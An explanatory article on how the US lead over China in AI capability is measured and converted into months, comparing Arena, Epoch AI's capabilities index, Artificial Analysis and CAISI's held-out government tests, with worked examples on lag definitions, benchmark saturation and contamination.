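# How the lead of one AI developer or nation over another is measured, and how far the figures can be trusted

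## What a lead is and how it becomes a number of months

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time that separates one developer or country from another at the same level of capability. People quote it most often for the United States over China, and the 2026 figures for that pair were given either as a percentage, at about 3 per cent, or as time, at three to eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, gave the best American model an advantage of 2.7 per cent in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the advantage at around 3 per cent in October. The Chinese developer DeepSeek conceded that its V4 model, released in April, trailed the best systems by three to six months, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI, a research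 organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI systems for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

These figures measure different things. The percentages compare two scores at one moment, the seven months is an average over about three years, and DeepSeek and CAISI tested the same model on different tasks. Judging how much the figures really disagree requires knowing how each was produced, and explaining that requires a few terms.

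The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and the "public frontier" includes only released models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, and a capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The leader's lead and the follower's lag are measured in time, while the score gap between them is measured in points on some scale.

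### The choices behind a figure

Anyone who measures a lead must choose whom to compare. Stanford HAI takes its scores from Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first there with 1,503 points, 39 above the best Chinese model and 49 above the best open-weight model. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, the fourth-placed American company, was only 22 points. Writers often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. This is partly justified, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, as Epoch AI points out. But the two gaps can differ, and in March they did so by ten points.

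The choice of test matters at least as much. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, a pseudonymous analysis by scaling01 (2026). But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Averaging over many skills does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose what goes into the average. scaling01 fitted trend lines to two popular indexes and got a Chinese lag of 2.9 months on one and 6.1 months on the other. The index with the shorter lag gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

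The length of a lead also depends on the date from which it is counted. There are at least three options: the day a model's training ends, the day its developer's staff begin to use it, and the day of release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched the model on 7 April. Counting from the earlier date adds six weeks to the lag of any rival that later matches the model. Rivals also use their own models before release, so the fair correction is the difference between the two developers' delays, which outsiders rarely know. Most estimates use release dates because those are public.

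The last choice is whether to measure the gap backward or forward in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which an estimator can look up in the record of past models. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position, which is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's chips, staff and methods. scaling01 notes that when someone gives a lag in months without saying which kind it is, it is typically the backward-looking one.

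### An invented example

Suppose two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, are measured on the same scale. Alder's best model scores 120 today and Birch's scores 112. Alder has been gaining one point a month, so it was at 112 eight months ago, and the backward-looking gap is eight months. If Birch also gains one point a month, it will reach 120 in eight months, so the forward-looking gap is also eight months.

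The forward-looking gap grows to twelve months if Birch gains only 8 points a year, and shrinks to six if it gains 16. The backward-looking gap stays the same in both cases, because it depends only on Alder's past scores and Birch's score today.

| Score gap of 8 points | Alder's gain per year | Birch's gain per year | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 12 | 12 | 8 months | 8 months |
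| Birch slower | 12 | 8 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Birch faster | 12 | 16 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Both twice as fast | 24 | 24 | 4 months | 4 months |

Both gaps time a crossing of the same stretch of the scale, from 112 to 120. The backward-looking gap is the time Alder took to cross it and the forward-looking gap is the time Birch will take. If both companies climb in straight lines, the two gaps are equal only when the lines are equally steep. (If the lines bend, the gaps still agree so long as Birch repeats Alder's path exactly, at a fixed delay. That is a lot to ask of a rival.)

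The time Birch needs to catch up differs from both gaps because Alder keeps improving. In the third row, Birch gains four points a year on Alder and catches up in two years, but in the first row it never catches up.

The last row shows what happens when progress speeds up. The companies are still 8 points apart, but the lag has halved because both now cover 8 points in half the time. If Birch had instead stayed eight months behind while both doubled their pace, the score gap would have grown from 8 points to 16. Using the same data, one commentator could then correctly report that the gap had doubled, measured in points, and another that it had not changed, measured in months.

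### From points to months

The arithmetic of the example gives the general conversion:

months of lag = 12 × score gap ÷ points gained per year

A backward-looking gap uses the leader's rate over the stretch in question as the denominator, while a forward-looking gap uses the follower's expected rate.

The number of months depends heavily on that denominator. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap is therefore a lag of fourteen months at the old pace and six months at the new one.

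Epoch AI records a Chinese lag of fourteen months for May 2024, the longest in its series. On its current scores, the best Chinese model that month was only about four points below the best American one. The American frontier had barely moved in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a small gap in points corresponded to a long lag in months. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about five points below the American frontier, a slightly larger gap than in 2024, but its lag was only about five months. Much of the fall in the lag between those two dates happened because each point corresponded to fewer months.

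Converting a lead into months also makes percentage leads easier to interpret. Arena's scale, like the chess ratings it is modelled on, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would cut the American lead from 2.7 per cent to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models. The 39-point gap behind the percentage is meaningful, however, and can be converted into time. The best American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or roughly 90 points a year. At that rate, 39 points is a little over five months. This is a crude estimate from two dates, but it suggests that "2.7 per cent" and "about half a year" may describe much the same gap, even though they leave very different impressions.

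The same formula converts errors in the scores into errors in the lag. At 14 points a year, each point on Epoch AI's index corresponds to about 26 days. The 90 per cent interval around Kimi K3's score is five points wide, which is more than four months and nearly as long as the lag itself. This interval somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since errors that affect two models alike cancel when their scores are subtracted, but it is still a reason to distrust any lag quoted to the nearest week.

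### Models arrive in steps

In the examples so far, Alder's and Birch's scores rose smoothly. Real developers release models weeks or months apart, so their best scores rise in jumps. Suppose Alder released a model ten months ago that scored 110 and another six months ago that scored 114, and Birch's new model scores 112. Alder's best model never scored exactly 112, so the estimator has to decide which date to count from.

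Counting from the next model above (the 114) gives a lag of six months. This is the low answer, since Alder had already passed 112 by then. Counting from the next model below (the 110) gives ten months, the high answer. A third method is to fit a line through all of Alder's models and find where it crosses 112, which here gives eight months. scaling01 prefers the fitted line because it isn't biased toward a high or low answer and shows whether the gap is growing. But scaling01 concedes that the answer depends on the shape of line one chooses, and that a line smooths over any real break in the trend, including a sudden jump by the follower.

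Published estimates differ on this point. For each day, Epoch AI measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. This amounts to counting from the next model above, and Epoch AI also treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Both choices tend to shorten the lag. CAISI fits trend lines instead. For Kimi K3, scaling01 reported a lag of 4.4 months counting from the next model above, 5.3 from the next below, and 6.1 using fitted lines. The fitted-line figure can fall outside the range of the other two because it compares the two countries' trends, whereas the others place one model between its neighbours. scaling01 also projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its April launch, depending on whether one extends Moonshot's trend or that of Chinese models as a whole.

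Because progress comes in steps, the lag also depends on when it is measured. If one counts from actual releases, Birch's lag grows by a day every day that Birch releases nothing, then drops by months when it does release something. Newspapers ask for a figure in the week of a follower's big release, when the lag is near the bottom of its range. A single headline figure doesn't correct for this, but averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does, will.

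### Why anyone wants the number

The number of months matters because people read it as time the leader could spend on caution. By this reasoning, a developer that is eight months ahead can spend up to eight months on safety testing or security and still be first. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a larger lead would give an American national project "more breathing room". They consider such a race highly dangerous and do not recommend it, but argue that any strategy built on a US advantage needs an accurate measurement of that advantage, one that covers China's chip production and its chances of obtaining American models by theft or open release.

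On this reading, the number should be a forward-looking gap. Suppose Alder stops at 120 to run tests while Birch continues to gain 8 points a year. Alder then has twelve months before Birch catches up, even though the backward-looking figure is eight months. If Birch gains 16 points a year, Alder has six months.

Even the forward-looking gap assumes that Birch's pace stays the same once Alder stops. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to the usual figure for this reason. They argue that we need to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down, and they divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through routes such as distillation and smuggled chips. If some of Birch's 8 points a year come from copying Alder's models, Alder could lengthen the twelve-month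 gap by making copying harder, but measuring today's lag would not show by how much.

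## Lags read from combined public benchmarks

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led every American model on one public test and trailed the best of them by more than seven months on another. Voters in Arena's ranking for front-end code (the part of a website that users see) put it first with 1,679 points, 48 more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90. scaling01 found that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which was by then a seven-month-old model.

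Anyone who wants a single figure has to merge such results. Two of the most popular indexes merge them in different ways, and their estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed by a factor of about three.

### One scale for many tests

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100. The company chooses the weights. scaling01 objects that the average also does not account for how hard each benchmark is or how well it separates models.

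Epoch AI builds its capabilities index (the ECI) with item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form the method assumes that

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A student whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of answering it. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. The statistician searches for the set of values that best reproduces all the observed answers at once.

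The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question and the share of tasks solved as the probability. It also adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50 per cent, and its slope is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 145 should then score 50 per cent, a model at 152 should score 80, and a model at 138 should score 20. With a slope of 0.4, the model at 152 would score 94 and the model at 138 would score 6. A steep benchmark is therefore very good at ranking models near its difficulty but nearly useless for ranking models far from it.

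The practical advantages of this method are that the fit sets each benchmark's weight and that models can be placed on one scale without having taken all the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. The index uses more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*. But people still choose which benchmarks to include, and the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Kimi K3 is hard to describe this way because it ranks first in front-end code but far down in mathematics.

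The fit determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores can change when new results are added. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in October 2025, 146.8 in the December 2025 data and 147.1 in September 2026. Part of the first increase may come from a change of method, since Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index now uses each model's best result across its settings. That increase of 2.6 points equals more than two months of progress at the current pace, although o3 itself had not changed. In October it was two points behind the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by December it was ahead. A lag is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same edition of the index.

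### Epoch AI's lag between the United States and China

Epoch AI calculates the Chinese lag by first listing the models that were their country's best when released. It drops the first model on each list (Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B) because the data start only in January 2023 and these two were probably not at the true frontier. For each day, it then finds the last time the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese one, give or take a point, and averages the resulting lags.

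The mean lag is seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, in data that run to December 2025. That mean covers time both before and after April 2024, when the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A single case shows how much depends on details. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025, and it scored 145.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first published on 25 March, scored 144.0. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. The Chinese model had passed Gemini but not o3, which was 1.5 points better and so outside the one-point allowance. Its lag is four months if one counts from Gemini and 3.3 months if one counts from o3. That is a difference of three weeks from the choice of neighbour alone. (Even the starting date is soft. Epoch AI also lists a release date of 9 April for the same Gemini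 preview, and its later data have 31 March.)

The rule's wording implies counting from o3's release, because the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one until o3 came out. But that gives 3.3 months, which is below the published minimum of four. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows the mismatch more clearly. On the September 2026 scores it falls between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, and its lag is 4.3 months counted from o1-mini but only 1.1 counted from o1. Epoch AI therefore appears to have counted from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one had matched. If so, seven months is a high estimate of the lag, although the rule's wording suggests a low one.

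The uncertainty in the scores matters more than the choice of neighbour. On the September 2026 scores, Qwen3-235B-Thinking has a 90 per cent interval from 142.7 to 147.6. The low end is level with o1, which was seven months old when Qwen came out, and the high end is just above o3-pro, the best American model at the time. So this one model's interval covers lags from seven months to zero. Shared errors again make the true uncertainty somewhat smaller, but a single release cannot give the lag to the nearest month.

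The table applies the same calculation to five newer Chinese models, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data. It gives each model's lag on its release day, counted both ways and without the one-point allowance.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Lag from next US model above | Lag from next US model below | Points behind best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months | 3.0 |
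| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months | 5.2 |

The lag grew between mid-2025 and early 2026, then shrank a little. These figures all give the lag on the day of a release, when it is lowest. No Chinese model in the September data beats Kimi K3, so by 1 September China's lag had risen to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. That is close to the long-run average, so it is hard to argue from this index that China had caught up or fallen further behind by the end of the summer.

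### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models separately. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. The detailed calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average of four months and described the gap as slightly larger than before. I would not read much into the increase, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method changed between the two calculations.

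The three-month open-weight lag is less than half the average Chinese lag, measured on the same index over nearly the same years. One reason is that, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag was zero while Chinese models were still behind. Another is that the open-weight estimate treats ties more generously, which also explains a puzzle in the 2026 figures.

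Epoch AI puts the average score gap for January to May 2026 at 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. At the trend of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points should take about seven months, yet the reported lag is four. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. It estimates the uncertainty in its scores by drawing random samples from its benchmark results and refitting the whole index to each sample, which produces many slightly different versions of every score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these versions, so it can qualify even when its central estimate is lower. The score gap is simply the difference between central estimates and makes no such allowance for uncertainty.

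When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month probably comes from rounding and from the gaps between model releases. Leading American models came out about six weeks apart in this period, so counting from the next model above, rather than from a smooth trend line, shortens the lag by about three weeks on average.

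Under the 5 per cent rule, the measured lag depends partly on how many benchmark results Epoch AI has. With fewer results, its scores would be less certain, more pairs of models would count as tied, and the measured lag would shrink without any change in the models. Six months is therefore the better central estimate for early 2026, and four is closer to a lower bound.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

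On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. scaling01 gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, which is the range between those two ages in months. Interpolating between them gives about 1.5 months.

Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 first predicted one from the model's Artificial Analysis score. The Artificial Analysis index is capped at 100 and the ECI has no upper limit, so scaling01 applied the inverse of σ to the Artificial Analysis scores before fitting a line. This reduced the average error by 37 per cent compared with an ordinary straight line and gave a predicted ECI of 158.3. Once Epoch AI had released some of its own test results, scaling01 used them to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5 and considered that figure more accurate. Epoch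 AI's September data gives a score of 157.3, which is closer to the original prediction.

This revision barely changed the lag. Both 155.5 and 157.3 were between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro in their respective editions of the index, so the range is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. Interpolation moves the central figure only from 5.3 months to 4.9. Comparing the ends of the 90 per cent interval with the American record in the same way gives a lag of 3.8 to 7.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of 1.5 months, which is outside that range. Noise in the ECI scores is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two indexes, which measure different things.

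The projected gap to Claude Mythos Preview was longer. scaling01 estimated that model's ECI at 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year and its Chinese rival Z.ai 16.2. At those rates, both companies would reach 161 in the last days of December 2026, almost nine months after Mythos Preview launched. The 90 per cent ranges for this gap, taking the two companies together, ran from 6.6 to 12.5 months. Kimi K3's later, higher score would bring Moonshot's date forward somewhat. Sentinel, which publishes forecasts, put the chance of a Chinese model reaching an ECI of 160 by March 2027 at 73 per cent.

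The press mostly followed the rankings that favoured Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena's results and contrasted them with earlier estimates of a six to 12 month gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi pointed out that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests that Kimi K3 continued the steady improvement of Chinese models.

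By December the Artificial Analysis index showed a wider gap. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points, but Artificial Analysis had changed its test in between. Version 5 of the index gives 60 per cent of the weight to questions that are not public and 55 per cent to complex agent tasks, in which a model does a long piece of work by itself. The change of scale is clear from the scores, since Kimi K3 had 57 points in July, ten more than the best Chinese model had in December.

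But some of the widening was real. Huxiu reports that in little more than a month, new American releases raised the top American score by seven points while the top Chinese score rose by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require the version 5 scores of older American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

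### Why a percentage is not a time

Behind Stanford's 2.7 per cent was a gap of 39 points on Arena. As in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the opponent in place of the question. A 39-point difference means that voters who compared the best American and the best Chinese answers in March 2026 would have preferred the American one about 56 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 in front-end code in July corresponds to 57 per cent. The two leads were therefore small and about the same size, but a win rate does not show how many months ahead the leader is.

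Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, publishes a different percentage, which put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence linked the June figure to GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that did well in programming. On Epoch AI's index the gap widened that month, so whether China appeared to be catching up depended on the measure used. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, below the 153.6 that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had reached in May, while Claude Fable 5 raised the American best from 161.7 to 162.5.

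Gaps between percentage scores also tend to shrink by themselves on tests with a maximum score. The invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 shows why. Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 14 ECI points a year, and the follower stays exactly six months, or 7 points, behind.

| Time | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
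|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 145 | 138 | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 152 | 145 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 159 | 152 | 94% | 80% | 14 points | 6 months |
| After 18 months | 166 | 159 | 98.5% | 94% | 4 points | 6 months |
| After 24 months | 173 | 166 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 1 point | 6 months |

The score gap falls from 30 points to 1 although the follower is no closer in time. The benchmark is saturated, meaning both models score so near the maximum that it barely separates them. Saturation could explain part of a slow decline, such as Bloomberg Intelligence's over a year. It is a poor explanation for a fall from 9 to 6 per cent within a month, which new models explain better.

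Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove a general version of this result. They compare a rich developer whose effective training compute grows as b^t with a poor one whose compute grows as a^t, where b is greater than a and both are greater than 1. Let P be any smooth measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. If P has an upper limit, then

P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t grows

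where C is the compute with which both start. The proof is short. Both developers' scores keep rising towards the same limit, so the difference between them must vanish. It vanishes even though the rich developer's advantage in compute grows without end. An unlimited scale can behave very differently. If performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the score gap grows for ever, at a rate of log b − log a. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues that found roughly this relation for a capability index built with item response theory.

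The right scale depends on what the model is used for. A model that scores 98.5 per cent is only about one point behind one that scores 99.6, but it fails nearly four times as often. That difference hardly matters for drafting an email, but it matters a great deal for a task of a hundred steps that must all succeed.

Measuring the gap in time avoids much of this difficulty. The backward-looking gap depends on the date when the leader had the follower's current score. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that date, so the last column of the table stays constant. Saturation still magnifies errors. At the start of the example, the leader gains 30 percentage points in six months, so an error of one percentage point in the follower's score shifts the lag by about six days. By the end, the leader gains one point in six months, and the same error shifts the lag by more than five months.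 If the estimator also treats close scores as ties, the lag on a saturated test can drop to zero.

### What speaks for the indexes

Combined indexes are a reasonable way to handle saturation. Under item response theory, a benchmark that every leading model has nearly solved adds little to the comparison between them, and harder benchmarks count for more. These indexes can therefore still measure improvement after models have saturated individual benchmarks.

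The indexes also agree fairly well on the broad order of models. scaling01 found a high correlation between the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, and the prediction of Kimi K3's ECI from the Artificial Analysis index was only one point off the September score. The order is less reliable among models with similar scores, as the reversal between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, and measuring a lag in months depends on comparing such models. A one-point error is small compared with the roughly 30 points the frontier has gained since 2023, but it shifts the estimated lag by nearly a month.

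Unlike most estimates of a lead, these lags can also be recalculated under different assumptions. Epoch AI publishes its scores, release dates and uncertainty intervals, so a critic can use another neighbour or another definition of a tie and see how much the answer changes.

Better statistics cannot fix problems in the underlying data, however. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. Open-weight models can still do well on private tests. On AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps entirely private, Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, 31 behind Claude Fable 5.

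## Government tests on tasks the developers have not seen

Public benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or close copies of them. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen without intent to cheat. Contamination distorts the measured lag mainly when one model has seen more of the questions than the other, because if both have seen the same questions, both scores rise and much of the error cancels.

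Selective reporting has the same effect. Suppose Birch, the follower in the earlier example, trails Alder on 13 benchmarks, by two months on the first, three on the second, and so on up to 14 on the last. Its average lag is eight months. If Birch publishes only its best six results, the average falls to four and a half months, even though every published score is accurate.

A tester can guard against contamination by using held-out tests, whose tasks are not public, and against selective reporting by committing to a list of benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI did both in April 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models.

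### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains, including two held-out tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison.

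| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
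| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

CAISI combined these results using item response theory, as Epoch AI does, but it treated each task as an exam question, whereas Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one. It weighted the five domains equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain. V4 scored 800 points, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Opus 4.6 scored 999.

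On this scale 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 correspond to

odds ratio = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about six times in ten. Each score has a 95 per cent interval of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap lies between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio between 11 and 18. (The averages on any one benchmark differ by less than this. On CTF-Archive the ratio is about 5 to 1, partly because a benchmark contains tasks so easy or so hard that both models get the same result.)

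V4 scored 800 points, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and the best Chinese models over time, and the American line tends to run roughly eight months ahead, so the gap is not specific to V4.

### Where the eight months come from

Nearly all of the difference comes from three benchmarks, CTF-Archive (a set of 285 difficult cybersecurity exercises), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points. On the other six, it trailed by at most seven. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but its overall score was still 199 points lower.

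The weights add to the effect. CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain. If CAISI's equal weighting of domains applies to only the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, those two count for a fifth of the result each and PortBench for a tenth, so the three together make up half of the total. The three mathematics tests, which both models have nearly saturated, share a fifth.

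Older results support the same point. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for GPT-5 alongside its test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Four of the benchmarks it used also appear in the V4 evaluation, and V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four: 74 per cent against 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 against 92 on SMT. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, so differences of a few points mean little. But the finding that V4 is only as good as GPT-5 must rest mainly on other tests.

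The three large gaps could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public benchmarks, but they fit at least as well with V4 being weaker at long and unfamiliar tasks. The software tests come closest to a fair comparison, because SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would PortBench simply being harder. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI tested in the same round, scored 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost exactly the same as V4. If V4's public score is inflated, GPT-5.4 mini's probably is too. The largest gap is also on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive, where contamination would be expected to narrow it.

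### Three lags for one model

CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with a lag of about two months, which it drew from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On those benchmarks, CAISI wrote, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. DeepSeek itself had written of a lag of three to six months, not two, although news accounts tend to present such contrasts as the correction of a boast.

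DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with three American and two Chinese rivals on 22 benchmarks. V4 came first on three of them, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. DeepSeek's own table also shows several weaknesses. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4 scored 58 per cent against 76 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 38 against 61.

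DeepSeek's estimate of its lag, "approximately 3 to 6 months", covers only standard reasoning benchmarks. On those, V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek showed no calculation for the range, which appears to be rounded from those models' release dates. It gave no figure in months for agent work, but reported that V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in internal tests and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the model for CFR, estimated that the comparison models were roughly half a year old and considered DeepSeek's admission broadly consistent with the usual estimate of seven months.

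The three figures conflict less than they seem to. The two-month figure covers the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, DeepSeek's range of three to six months covers reasoning, and CAISI's eight-month figure covers a suite in which cybersecurity and abstract puzzles weigh as much as mathematics and science. DeepSeek's range is probably the better guide for someone who wants a model to solve exam-style problems, and CAISI's figure for someone who wants it to do long, independent work on unfamiliar tasks.

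### GLM-5.2 and the choice of skill

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's, from February 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). That is a lag of six months overall and four in cyber.

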